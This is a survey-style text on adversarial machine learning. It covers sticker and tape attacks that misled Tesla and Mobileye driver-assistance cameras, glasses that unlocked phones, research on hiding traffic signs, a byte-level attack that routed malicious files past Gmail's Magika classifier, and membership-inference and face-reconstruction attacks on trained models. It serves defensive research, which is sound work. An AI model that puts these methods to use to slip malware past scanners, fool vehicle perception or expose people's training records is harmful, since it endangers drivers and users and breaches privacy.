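### Early tests on cars and phones

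*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent, describes attacks on the driver-assistance system of a Tesla Model S. The lab's researchers first tried to stop the car from detecting a lane line. They had already broken into the car's computer, so they could feed altered pictures to the lane-recognition network and read the output. Faint changes to the pictures had almost no effect. Patches stuck around a real line did hide it, but the researchers expected a driver to notice even the smallest arrangement that worked. They suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many broken and partly covered lines.

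The lab had more success with a false lane line made of a few small stickers on the ground at an intersection. The network detected the stickers as the continuation of a lane, and the car steered itself into the lane for oncoming traffic. This attack did not require the earlier break-in. The lab found that the steering relied only on the lines the cameras detected, and argued that a car able to recognise an oncoming lane could have ignored the stickers.

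In a reply that Tencent Keen Security Lab published with its findings, Tesla said this was "not a real-world concern", since a driver can take over at any time and should be ready to. This is a fair answer for attentive drivers, who can notice the car heading the wrong way even if they miss the stickers, but it doesn't address inattentive ones. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, called the research "solid work", though, according to the South China Morning Post. The lab also switched on the car's automatic wipers in dry weather by showing a computed picture on a television in front of the windscreen. Tesla said this was neither a realistic situation nor a safety problem.

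In 2020 the security company McAfee reported a test on two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, that read speed limits with a Mobileye camera. McAfee's researchers designed stickers to fool their own classifier and found that the stickers also fooled the camera. They then tried fewer stickers, until a single strip of black tape about 5 centimetres long, which lengthened the middle bar of the 3 on a 35 mph sign, was enough to make the camera read 85. When the driver of a suitably equipped car set the cruise control to adopt the speed on the sign, the car began to accelerate. MIT Technology Review reported that both cars sped up by 50 miles per hour, but McAfee's account says that its testers braked well before 85.

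The tape test supports Gilmer and colleagues' view that attackers often do not need a computed pattern. McAfee had told both companies in autumn 2019, and neither had announced plans to fix the cameras already on the road. Mobileye said newer versions dealt with the problem, and a 2020 car with a newer camera did not misread the sign in McAfee's very limited testing. A company statement in Fortune (2020), apparently from Mobileye, added that self-driving cars would also use sources other than cameras, such as crowd-sourced maps.

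A phone's face recognition is easier to attack than a moving car because the attacker controls the distance and the light. The Chinese company RealAI computed a pattern from a photograph of a phone's owner, printed it and attached it to a pair of glasses that a tester wore. Kang (2021) reports in *Special glasses make face recognition of 19 Android phones useless* that 19 of 20 phones unlocked within 15 minutes. All 19 were Android phones from the five leading Chinese brands, and the other was an iPhone 11. The testers also passed the face checks of some government and financial apps and opened a bank account online in the owner's name. Kang reports no reply from any of the manufacturers.

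Face unlock has other weaknesses. The security company IOActive (2022) got past the face recognition on every device it tried for at least one participant, and notified the companies affected. Its test equipment included masks modelled from photographs. Speight, the smartphone expert at the British consumer organisation Which?, reports an exploitable flaw in phones from major brands including Motorola, OnePlus and Samsung. He exempts iPhones, recent Google Pixels and a few expensive Android models. Computed glasses are therefore one of several options for a thief, and probably not the simplest.

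These tests showed that particular products could fail under conditions the testers arranged. They could not show how widely any one attack would work, because the car tests covered only one or two models and each team tried only its own methods.

### Three published attacks on four cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested other researchers' published attacks on four car models from 2023 or 2024, which they borrowed or rented. They list the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson as candidates but do not say which four they tested.

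The tests used hiding attacks, in which stickers stop a car from detecting a real sign. An appearing attack does the opposite and makes a car detect a sign where there is no genuine one. Three published hiding attacks, RP2 (2018), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022), were the best candidates for a transfer attack on an unknown product because they had already worked on models they weren't designed for. RP2 is a later version of the stop-sign stickers by Eykholt and colleagues.

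None of the inventors had released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with the inventors' advice. Under the original test conditions, the rebuilt RP2 succeeded 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 63.5 percent in its own paper. FTE matched its published rate almost exactly, and SIB did much better than its own. Flaws in the rebuilt attacks are therefore unlikely to explain the later results.

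The tests took place on the empty roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. Each car started about 50 metres from a stop sign or a 25 mph speed-limit sign and drove towards it at 5 mph. One car could recognise both signs, one only the stop sign and two only the speed limit, which makes five combinations of car and sign. Wang and colleagues computed each of the three attacks on two surrogate models, which gave 30 tests, and ran each test three times.

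An attack counted as successful only if the driver would have missed the information. For a stop sign, this meant that the dashboard did not show the sign before the car reached it. For a speed limit sign, it meant that the dashboard did not show the limit as the car passed, because these cars show a new limit only from the point where it applies. Every car displayed unaltered signs correctly every time.

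The attack failed on all three runs in 28 of the 30 tests and succeeded on all three in the other two. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with the average of 51.6 percent that the original papers reported for transfer to other models. Published results were also a poor guide to which attack would work. FTE had the best published transfer rate, 89.8 percent, and a reported success against a commercial car, but it failed on all four cars. One of the two successes came from RP2, which had a published transfer rate of 18.9 percent, and the other came from SIB.

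Both successes hid the stop sign from the one car that could recognise both signs. The attacks failed to hide the speed-limit sign from that car. The low average is little reassurance to anyone who drives this model, since the altered stop sign disappeared from the display on every run. Wang and colleagues reported the weakness to the manufacturer. They could not determine why the car's stop-sign recognition was weaker than that of the research models. Their guesses include an older network design and settings chosen to avoid false alarms.

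Each test had only three runs, and an attack that works half the time would still fail all three in one case out of eight. But the attacks failed in every run of all 28 tests, so few of them can have worked that often. More runs would have been difficult because each set of signs already took over two hours per car, and the light would have changed.

### How one detection can defeat a hiding attack

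Wang and colleagues found that the failures may come from how the software handles a sign after detecting it. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, took it away, waited for up to a minute and then drove the car past the empty spot. Three of the four cars behaved in every trial as if the sign were still there. They displayed the speed limit as they passed the spot, or kept the stop sign on the display until they had passed it. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorization, meaning that the system stores a detected sign and its position until the car has gone by. The usual software for tracking objects from frame to frame keeps a lost object for less than three seconds.

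A hiding attack on such a car has to work at every moment when the camera could detect the sign. Suppose there are ten such moments, the attack has a 90 percent chance of success at each, and the outcomes are independent. The sign stays hidden throughout with probability

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

An appearing attack has to work only once. If it also has a 90 percent chance of working at each of the ten moments, the probability that it fails at all ten is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. Even with a 10 percent chance at each moment, it has a 65 percent chance of putting a false sign on the display.

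Most earlier studies averaged the success rate over all frames or distances, which conceals this difference. An attack that always works in the far half of the approach and never in the near half scores 50 percent. On a car with spatial memorization, an attack with this pattern would always succeed if it aimed to create a false sign and always fail if it aimed to hide a real one.

Wang and colleagues therefore proposed two new measures. Let d be the distance over which the model can normally detect the sign, v the car's speed and t the time the system needs to detect and store a sign. The car then has m = d/(vt) chances to store it. Divide the distance into n equal stretches, and let fᵢ be the attack's measured success rate in stretch i. The estimated system-level success rates are

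hiding: the product over all i of fᵢ^(m/n),

appearing: 1 − the product over all i of (1 − fᵢ)^(m/n).

For example, a car that travels at 30 miles per hour (13.4 metres a second) and needs half a second to store a sign has about 4.5 chances to do so in the last 30 metres. If the attack hides the sign 95 percent of the time in five of six stretches but only 10 percent of the time in the sixth, the old average is 81 percent. The new measure gives 15 percent because of the sixth stretch.

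The gap between the overall success rates of hiding and appearing attacks is widest when each attempt has a 50 percent chance of success. With five attempts, the formulas give 3.1 percent for hiding and 96.9 percent for appearing.

Wang and colleagues then printed the attacks again, photographed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away and recalculated their success on research models. The table compares the old average with the new measure, which they averaged over speeds of 25 to 35 miles per hour and a range of storage times. The white-box columns show results on the model each attack was designed for, and the transfer columns show averages over six other models.

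| Hiding attack | White-box, old average | White-box, new measure | Transfer, old average | Transfer, new measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

In the white-box test, RP2 hid the sign almost every time beyond 20 metres, but only 10 percent of the time between 5 and 10 metres.

The new measure also reverses a comparison between two attacks from the paper that introduced SIB. By the old average, the paper's hiding attack looked about three times as effective as its appearing attack in the white-box setting. By the new measure, the appearing attack succeeds 87.6 percent of the time and the hiding attack 45.1 percent. In transfer attacks, the rates are 64.2 and 12.4 percent. The paper also proposed a refinement for appearing attacks, which raised the old average from below 70 to above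 80 percent. It raised the new measure only from 98.2 to 100 percent, so the unrefined version would have been good enough against a car with spatial memorization.

Spatial memorization cannot explain every failed attack on the rooftop sign, because all six attacks failed on the one car of the four that did not memorize signs. The two attacks that hid the stop sign worked on a car that does memorize signs, so they must have hidden it for the whole approach. Maps cannot explain the failures either, since no map contains a temporary sign on a roof. Some of the failures probably come from the usual mismatch between the surrogate model and the target.

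The formulas also assume that the outcomes at different moments are independent, which is probably false because neighbouring frames look alike. If the outcomes are dependent, the formulas underestimate how often hiding attacks succeed and overestimate how often appearing attacks do. Every test on the roof ended in either three successes or three failures, which looks more like fixed outcomes than a series of independent chances.

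The low speed may also have helped the cars. A car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 miles per hour but less than 4 seconds at 30, so at the higher speed its camera has far fewer chances to detect the real sign. A hiding attack that failed on the roof might therefore do better on a street.

Wang and colleagues did not test appearing attacks on the four cars, so their high figures for these attacks come only from research models. Two older tests suggest that products are also vulnerable to false objects. Tencent's lab found it easier to create a false lane line than to hide a real one. *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera* (2021) reports that a traffic sign projected from a drone made a Mobileye 630 Pro, a driver-assistance device, issue a false notification.

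McAfee's tape belongs to neither category, because it changed one speed limit into another. Spatial memorization would affect this attack differently depending on whether a later reading replaces the stored one. If it does, the attack has to work when the car is closest to the sign and the camera has the clearest view. If the first reading is kept, the attack has to work only from far away.

### The file router in Gmail

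Attackers have an obvious motive to fool malware scanners. Cylance's scanner used a trained model to score programs. In 2019 Skylight Cyber, an Australian security company, added text from a computer game to malware and found that the scanner then rated most of the samples it tried as harmless. Cylance's owner, BlackBerry, replied that this was not a universal bypass and updated the product.

Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, studied a larger system with help from its operator. Most of them worked at Google, and the Gmail team gave permission for the tests. Gmail scans attachments for malware, but running the most thorough scanners on every file would be too slow and expensive. It therefore works in steps:

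1. A fast check compares the file with signatures of known malware.
2. One or more programs identify the file's type, such as PDF or JavaScript.
3. Gmail sends the file to a scanner that specialises in that type.

Google's neural network Magika helps route files to the right scanner by identifying their types. If it misclassifies a malicious PDF as another type of file, the PDF may go to a scanner that isn't designed for PDFs. The attacker then doesn't have to evade the PDF scanner, the hardest part of the system to fool.

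Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, however large the file is. Nasr and colleagues first attacked it without checking whether the altered files still worked. Changing 5 bytes was enough to make Magika misidentify 90 percent of 1,130 files, which covered 113 types. They then tested seven common formats, including PDFs, Office documents and ZIP archives, and required the altered files to remain valid and keep their function. Here, changing 13 bytes gave a 90 percent success rate, and with more changes Magika misidentified every file.

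Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that a malware author has no need to keep the number of bytes small. They use the count as a rough measure of how hard the attack is and to compare defences.

The attack was white-box because Google had published Magika's code and parameters, and Gmail was running the same version. Nasr and colleagues suspected that the versions matched and confirmed it by sending files through Gmail and comparing its behaviour with that of the public version, a test that an outsider could also have run. The public Magika was an exact copy of the target, so the attack did not have to transfer from a surrogate to an unknown network, as the attacks on the four cars did.

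To test the whole system, Nasr and colleagues altered a malicious PDF and sent it to another account of their own, and Gmail delivered it. This shows that an error in Magika could let malware through Gmail, but the 90 percent rate applies to Magika alone. Gmail has other rules that make an attack harder. For example, it also considers a file's extension, and the demonstration worked only with a file that had none. Some devices would be unable to open such a file, and a recipient might be suspicious of it, although it did open on one version of Ubuntu. Nasr and colleagues checked that the malware still worked in the files used for this demonstration, but not in their other altered files.

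Gmail had good reasons to adopt Magika. Google reported that Magika identified file types 12 percent better than the older rule-based system, by a standard measure of accuracy, and that 11 percent more files reached specialised scanners as a result. Its developers never claimed it could resist attacks, and they invited people to look for adversarial examples. The weakness arose when Gmail began to rely on it for security in cases where the older tools were less accurate.

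This also partly answers Gilmer and colleagues' objection that attackers usually have an easier method. Rewriting malware so that a specialised scanner misses it takes a lot of skilled work, and Nasr and colleagues argue that misleading the router was easier. They worked with consenting staff and their own accounts, so the study does not show whether criminals had found the same weakness.

### A secret that the public model does not contain

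Gmail's simplest defence would have been to keep the public version of Magika and run a private one with different parameters. Nasr and colleagues tried several ways of doing this. They assumed the attacker knew the public model and the training method and could collect similar files and train surrogate models, but could not access the private parameters.

Retraining the same network from a different random start gave some protection against an attack designed on one surrogate. With 10 changed bytes, that attack fooled the private model 35 percent of the time, compared with about 90 percent for the white-box attack. But an attacker who trained several surrogates and looked for changes that fooled all of them came close to the white-box rate. Using a different network design made the attack harder but didn't stop it. Reading different parts of the file also made it harder, though an attacker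 with thousands of surrogates could still exceed 90 percent. Nasr and colleagues also trained the public model so that its gradients pointed in different directions from the private model's, but an attacker could again overcome the defence by using more surrogates.

Adversarial training had the same drawbacks as it does for images. Training against 10-byte changes reduced the model's accuracy on unaltered files from 99 to 97 percent, and training against 15-byte changes reduced it to below 90 percent. With the two-point drop, a service that used only this model would misidentify 20,000 more files in every million. Attacks that changed more bytes than the model was trained against still succeeded almost every time.

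The defence that Gmail adopted scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the network reads them, using one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally applies at least ten. Full encryption would make the bytes look random and leave the network nothing to learn from, but a single round preserves enough of the pattern for the network to tell file types apart. Google trains the private model on scrambled bytes. An attacker can train surrogates with other keys, but each key produces different patterns, so inputs that fool the surrogates are much less likely to fool the private model.

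Nasr and colleagues tested the scrambling against an attacker who had trained 512 surrogate models. Changing 50 bytes succeeded only 20 percent of the time, and they suspect some of those successes were ordinary errors by the model. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

Keeping a key secret is better than hiding the design, because Google can publish the method and still replace a stolen key by training a new model. But someone who obtains both the key and the parameters can still carry out a white-box attack. An attacker may also succeed by sending Gmail very many test files or by changing a large number of bytes, even at random. A 20 percent success rate may be enough for a criminal who can send many versions of the same file, unless Gmail notices the attempts.

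Nasr and colleagues say that more than a decade of research has failed to solve the problem of adversarial examples, and they do not claim to have solved it. They argue that a defender should make the model hard enough to attack that it is no longer the weakest part of the product. By this standard, a defence can be worth having even if a determined attacker can break it. They also defend Google's decision to publish Magika. The public parameters made the attack easier, but they also allowed researchers to study the weakness and develop a remedy.

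### The software around the model

The effect of a model's error depends on how the rest of the product uses its output. A car that remembers the signs it detects needs to detect a sign only once, so an attack that hides the sign must work every time the car could detect it. Gmail could act on a single answer about a file's type, so one error was enough to keep malware from reaching the right scanner. These design choices determined whether an attack succeeded, even though the car's designers presumably wanted a steady display and Gmail's engineers wanted fast, accurate scanning.

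A designer can change how many errors an attacker must cause. If Gmail sent doubtful files to several scanners, the attacker would have to fool all of them, but scanning would take more computation. If a car waited for several detections before storing a sign, it would be harder to fool with a false sign. But it would also be easier to make the car miss a real one, because the attack could succeed even if the car detected the sign a few times. The right number of detections depends on which mistake is more dangerous, and for a stop sign on a busy road, both can cause a crash.

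The figures for the four cars may not hold for other vehicles. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 percent of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate counts every car that the five candidate brands sold that year, but they tested only one model from each of four brands, and two models of the same brand may use different cameras or software. The tests recorded what the cars displayed but did not examine whether any car would have braked or accelerated by itself.

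Products also change after a test. The weakness that Nasr and colleagues found in Gmail was gone by the time they published it, and by 2020 new Teslas no longer used Mobileye's cameras. The 2026 tests on commercial vision-language models, cameras and driver-assistance software also covered particular versions. A manufacturer that updates a network may remove a weakness without knowing it was there, or introduce a new one.

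It is harder to check whether that has happened because Wang and colleagues agreed with the manufacturers to keep the models anonymous. The agreement gave the companies time to respond, but it prevents other researchers from repeating the tests on the same cars. Owners of the five candidate models cannot find out from the study whether theirs is the one that missed the stop sign.

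## Experiments on how robustness changes what a model reveals about its training data

Defences against adversarial examples can change how much a model reveals about the people whose records it was trained on. In the simplest form of membership inference, an insurer could use a single output from a hospital's cancer model to infer whether a customer's scan was in the model's training data.

The insurer sends the scan and guesses that it was in the training data if the model labels it correctly. Let a be the model's accuracy on its training scans and b its accuracy on new ones, and suppose that half the scans the insurer tests come from the training data. The guess is right for a share a of the training scans and a share 1 − b of the others, so overall it is right with probability

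(a + 1 − b) / 2 = 1/2 + (a − b) / 2.

Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, call this the gap attack and credit it to Yeom and colleagues. If the model correctly classifies 100 percent of its training scans and 95 percent of new scans, the insurer guesses correctly 52.5 percent of the time, hardly better than a coin toss.

The insurer can guess more accurately against a model with robust training. They look for a change within the budget ε that flips the label, and guess "member" if they find none. In the formula, a and b then stand for robust accuracy. Robust models often resist attacks on nearly all their training images but on far fewer new ones. With robust accuracy of 95 percent on training data and 45 percent on test data, the guess is right (0.95 + 0.55) / 2 = 75 percent of the time.

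### Six robust training methods

In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) measured this effect for six training methods. Three were forms of adversarial training, including the method of Mądry and colleagues. The other three were verifiable methods, which calculate an upper bound on the loss that any change within the budget could cause and train the model to keep that bound low.

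The attacker guessed "member" when the model's confidence in the correct label exceeded a threshold. Song and colleagues tried the confidence on the unaltered image, the confidence on the image altered by projected gradient descent and, for the verifiable methods, the lowest confidence the bound allowed. The table gives the best result for each model; random guessing would score 50 percent. Yale Face contains photographs of 38 people under different lighting, and Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothes.

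| Training method | Yale Face | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.9% | 57.1% | 57.4% |
| Adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues | 68.8% | 64.5% | 75.7% |
| Adversarial training with a penalty in place of a fixed budget | 64.1% | 59.5% | 67.2% |
| Adversarial training that compares outputs before and after the attack | 65.6% | 58.8% | 67.1% |
| Verifiable, duality | 64.5% | 50.6% | Not tested |
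| Verifiable, abstract interpretation | 67.1% | 50.8% | Not tested |
| Verifiable, interval bounds | 76.1% | 52.7% | Not tested |

The gap formula explains most of the highest CIFAR-10 figure. That network resisted attacks on 96.1 percent of its training images and 46.6 percent of the test images, so the simple guess would be right 74.7 percent of the time.

Song and colleagues conclude that all six methods make membership inference easier. Their results support this for faces, but on Fashion-MNIST the three verifiable methods leaked less than ordinary training. They attribute this to poor learning, because the verifiable models labelled only 75 to 90 percent of their own training pictures correctly and so behaved almost the same on those pictures as on new ones. To test this explanation, they applied one verifiable method to a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images, few enough for the network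 to learn well. Membership inference was correct up to 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 71.5 percent after ordinary training on the same images. When they raised the budget further, the network again learned its training images less well and the figure fell to 72.7 percent.

They also found that PixelDP, which does not protect training records, made membership inference easier.

These experiments assume a well-informed attacker. Song and colleagues chose the threshold after seeing which one gave the best result, and projected gradient descent needs white-box access. A real attacker would have to estimate the threshold from a surrogate model. Knowing the exact perturbation budget ε used in training matters less, since a rough guess worked nearly as well.

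### Why robust training exposes its training records

Ordinary training teaches a model to classify each training image correctly, while adversarial training also teaches it to classify every slightly altered copy correctly. Each image therefore has more influence on an adversarially trained model. Song and colleagues tested this by removing ten images from the CIFAR-10 training set, retraining a robust network and an ordinary one, and measuring how much each network's confidence on the missing images changed. They did this six times, with 60 images in all, and the robust network's confidence generally changed more.

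Other experiments varied one condition at a time. Membership inference was right 67.2 percent of the time when half the training images had adversarial versions, 72.2 percent when three quarters did, and 75.7 percent when all did. Its accuracy rose from 66.5 to 72.4 to 75.7 percent as the perturbation budget in training increased from 2 to 4 to 8 brightness levels. Larger networks also leaked more, because they had enough capacity to learn all the altered copies.

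The effect also appears outside image recognition. Adversarial training raised the success of membership inference from 55.4 to 60.1 percent for a network that recognised activities such as walking and sitting from a phone's motion sensors.

If the gap in robust accuracy causes the leak, narrowing the gap should reduce it. Song and colleagues added a penalty that made the network's internal scores for altered and unaltered images more similar. On Yale Face, robust accuracy on test images rose from 77.6 to 88.5 percent, while the accuracy of membership inference fell from 68.8 to 63.1 percent. On Fashion-MNIST, membership inference accuracy fell from 64.5 to 51.5 percent, but accuracy on unaltered test images also fell, from 90.9 to 87.0 percent. A model can therefore become more robust on new images while leaking less, and Song and colleagues leave open whether robust training must always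 involve some loss of privacy.

### Averages and the people most at risk

In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2022), Carlini, Chien and colleagues objected to judging these attacks by their average accuracy. An attack that is right 60 percent of the time might do slightly better than chance on everyone, or it might identify the status of 20 percent of people with certainty and guess at random for the rest, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The second attack is much worse for the people it identifies. The researchers recommended measuring how many members an attack finds while wrongly flagging very few non-members.

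*AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025), which presents a software library for testing how defences affect other risks, cites results by this measure. One attack used 256 surrogate models against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and was right 63.8 percent of the time on average. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1 in 1,000 non-members as members, it found 8.4 percent of the members. If half the people an insurer tests are members, about 99 in 100 of those flagged at this setting are members. If only 1 in 100 of the people tested are members, fewer than half of those flagged are, because the many non-members produce more false positives than there are correct matches.

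Waheed and colleagues ran the attack on a network they had deliberately overfitted. The attack was right 60.7 percent of the time and identified 2.7 percent of members while wrongly flagging 1 percent of non-members. The network's accuracy was 94.2 percent on training data and 76.8 percent on test data, so the gap attack alone would be right 58.7 percent of the time. A well-trained model for labelling celebrity photographs was not vulnerable.

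These figures describe ordinary models. Song and colleagues reported averages, so their results do not show whether robust training spreads the extra risk evenly or concentrates it on a few people. However, one of their tables suggests that the risk varies widely, because their best attack on the robust CIFAR-10 network was right for 90.6 percent of the images in one class and 68.9 percent in another.

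Unusual records are likely to be the most exposed. Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that attackers could always improve their results by concentrating on images with few close neighbours in the inner layer of a surrogate model. Only differentially private training and a strong penalty on large parameters protected these images. For the hospital, they might be scans of patients with a rare disease.

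### Adversarial examples as a measuring tool

Many membership inference attacks, which try to determine whether a record was in a model's training data, rely on confidence scores. If the operator withholds those scores, an attacker can use adversarial examples to recover much of the same information from labels alone. A model tends to be more confident about records it was trained on, so changing its label for them usually takes a larger change to the input.

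For a linear classifier with two labels, confidence is exactly related to the distance from the boundary where the label flips. A record's score s determines the confidence, and the distance is |s| / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of the weight vector. With ‖w‖ = 2, a score of 4 means 98 percent confidence and a distance of 2, while a score of 1 means 73 percent confidence and a distance of 0.5. Anyone who can measure the distance, which is also the length of the smallest adversarial perturbation, therefore learns as much as they would from the confidence. Deep networks are only roughly linear near an image, so using distance in place of confidence needs testing on them.

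In the main attack by Choquette-Choo and colleagues, the attacker starts from an image with a different label and moves along the decision boundary towards the record, checking the label at each step. If the shortest distance found exceeds a threshold set using a surrogate model, the attacker guesses that the record was in the training data. On a CIFAR-10 network trained on 2,500 images, the attack used about 2,500 queries per record and performed as well as a white-box attack or the best attack using confidence scores. The researchers estimated the cost at about 25 cents a record.

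A version that needs fewer queries adds random noise to the record many times and counts how often the label stays the same. Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that, with fewer than 300 queries, this did better than their other label-only methods. An operator could limit queries, but they point out that an attacker can spread them over many accounts.

Li and Zhang (2020), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, developed a similar boundary attack that required no data like the target's. They also found that training records lie farther from the boundary than other records. In their second method, the attacker collects data similar to the target's, labels it by querying the target, trains a surrogate model on those labels and measures the surrogate's loss on the record being tested. In their most favourable CIFAR-10 test, this ranked a random member above a random non-member 94 percent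 of the time, compared with 81.5 percent for a guess based on whether the target's label was correct. The surrogate was trained on neither record, so the target's labels for other images had revealed some information about its training data.

Ordinary changes to an image can also reveal membership if training included them. Many developers train on shifted or rotated copies of images to improve accuracy on new ones. In one experiment, training with shifts of up to five pixels raised that accuracy from 49.7 to 58.7 percent. It also weakened attacks based on confidence or boundary distance, but strengthened an attack that checked the labels the model gave to shifted copies. Choquette-Choo and colleagues explain that the network had learned to recognise shifted copies of its training images in particular. Song and colleagues had found the same pattern with adversarial copies.

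*Privacy Leaks by Adversaries* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that counts steps instead of measuring distance. It runs standard methods for making adversarial examples and guesses that a record was in the training data if the record takes many steps. When the target model returned its probabilities, the attack did about as well as simple rules that read them directly. On CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, it was right 68.9 percent of the time for one network design and 83.6 percent for another, compared with 67.9 and 85.4 percent for the best simple rule. Its main attraction is that the same idea works with probabilities, labels alone or white-box access, without surrogate models.

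Xue and colleagues write that members lie closer to the boundary, but Li and Zhang measured the opposite. The claim also seems hard to reconcile with Xue and colleagues' own result, since a record closer to the boundary should generally take fewer steps to push across it. However, they show that records at similar distances can take different numbers of steps, so the step count may still be useful even if their explanation is wrong.

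### MemGuard hides the confidence scores

Jia and colleagues designed MemGuard (2019) against attackers who use confidence scores to identify training data. It adds noise to the scores after the model has computed them, without changing the top label. If the hospital's model gives a training scan 0.99 for "urgent" and 0.01 for "routine", MemGuard might report 0.60 and 0.40. The noisy scores act as an adversarial example against the attacker's own classifier, which has learned that members get very high scores and so classifies this scan as a non-member.

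MemGuard never changes the label, so a label-only attack gets the same answers with or without it. Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested the strongest version of MemGuard, which can change the scores in any way that keeps the label. The table gives the share of correct guesses on four common datasets.

| Records | Gap attack | Confidence attack, no defence | Confidence attack, MemGuard | Label-only attack, MemGuard |
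|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays in Texas | 73.9% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 80.3% |
| Purchases | 67.1% | 86.1% | 50.0% | 87.4% |
| Places visited | 72.1% | 92.6% | 50.0% | 89.2% |
| Census records | 58.7% | 59.9% | 50.0% | 58.7% |

MemGuard reduced the confidence attack to guessing, but the gap attack, which also needs only labels, still did better than chance on all four. Choquette-Choo and colleagues therefore recommend using the gap attack as a check. If a defence makes a sophisticated attack do worse than this trivial one, it has probably masked the signal that the sophisticated attack uses without stopping the leak. MemGuard's inventors had tested it with attacks tuned on undefended models, and the inventors of many defences against evasion had similarly left adaptive attacks out of their tests.

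The networks in the table learned from only 1,600 or 10,000 records and fitted them very closely, so they probably leak more than a model with plenty of training data would. The comparison between attacks is more useful than the percentages.

### Reconstructing faces

Model inversion starts without any record in hand. The attacker has white-box access to a face-recognition model and wants to see what one of the people it recognises looks like. They also have a face generator G, a program trained on other photographs that turns a list of numbers z into a realistic face. They choose a person c and search for the z that makes

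L(G(z), c)

as small as possible, where L is the loss of the target model. The search follows the gradient, as projected gradient descent does, but it changes the generator's input and not the pixels of a given picture. Researchers then ask a separate face classifier to name the person in the result. The share it names correctly is the reconstruction rate.

*Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) disputes an assumption often made by designers of defences, that such attacks work because a model retains too much information about its training pictures. The paper studies three defences meant to limit that information. MID and BiDO penalise statistical links between the pictures and what the network computes from them, while TL-DMI uses the private pictures to adjust only part of a network trained on other data. The table gives the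 paper's results for one network design and a collection of celebrity photographs, with budgets in brightness levels out of 255.

| Defence | Accuracy | Reconstruction rate | Robust accuracy, budget 0.13 | Robust accuracy, budget 0.64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 88.2% | 89.9% | 12.2% |
| BiDO | 92.8% | 78.0% | 84.7% | 12.1% |
| MID | 95.0% | 39.1% | 77.0% | 0.6% |
| TL-DMI | 91.1% | 19.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

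The defences that protected faces better also left the network easier to fool. Across 18 models, Torp and colleagues predicted the reconstruction rate from accuracy on unaltered pictures and robust accuracy at three tiny perturbation budgets. The prediction explained about 95 percent of the variation, and accuracy on unaltered pictures contributed almost nothing. A formula with five fitted numbers can fit 18 points closely without holding for other models, so new models would be a better test.

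They explain this using the non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues, which are faint patterns that help a model classify but mean nothing to people. If a model recognises someone by the shape of their nose, an attacker can reconstruct that nose, but a model that relies on faint patterns reveals little that a person could recognise.

To test whether this is a cause or merely a correlation, Torp and colleagues reversed adversarial training. For a picture x of person y, they chose another person y′, found the small change that made the network most inclined to answer y′, and trained the network to give that answer. The training loss was

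L(x, y) + λ × min L(x + δ, y′), over all δ in Δ,

where λ sets the weight of the second part. The second part rewards the network for following the faint pattern and ignoring the visible face. Of ten networks, they trained five in the ordinary way and five with this loss. The reconstruction rate fell from 84 to 6.5 percent.

Little practical robustness was at stake in the trade-off. With a budget of 8 brightness levels, every model in the comparison of existing defences scored zero, including the undefended ones. The trade-off appears only with changes smaller than one level, which an ordinary image file cannot store in a single pixel. An office that adopts one of these defences would have had no protection against the usual attack anyway. The loss would matter more to an office that wanted both privacy and real robustness.

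### Adaptive attacks on privacy defences

The trade-off did not hold for defences that disturb the gradients an attacker follows. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, suspected that these defences had performed well because the attacks were weak. They replaced the loss function in the standard attack and made the search steps ten times larger. On one dataset of celebrity faces, these changes multiplied the reconstruction rate by 1.16 to 6.59 for practical defences, common training methods and the undefended model.

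They also questioned the classifier that scores the reconstructions, since an ordinary classifier may respond to faint patterns rather than visible facial features. They rescored the same reconstructions with an adversarially trained classifier. NegLS and Trap-MID in the table are two of the defences that interfere with the attacker's search.

| Target model | Standard attack | Strongest attack | Standard attack, robust scorer |
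|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 82.3% | 96.9% | 46.3% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% | 13.1% |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% | 6.9% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% | 23.2% |
| Adversarial training, larger budget | 43.0% | 63.2% | 90.1% |
| Training towards non-robust features | 5.8% | 5.8% | 4.2% |

The adversarially trained network leaks about half as much as the undefended one when measured with the ordinary scorer, but almost twice as much when measured with the robust scorer. Smith and colleagues don't treat either scorer as correct. A robust scorer may give higher scores to reconstructions from a robust target because the two networks rely on similar features. Asking people to match the reconstructions to photographs would test more directly whether a face is recognisable.

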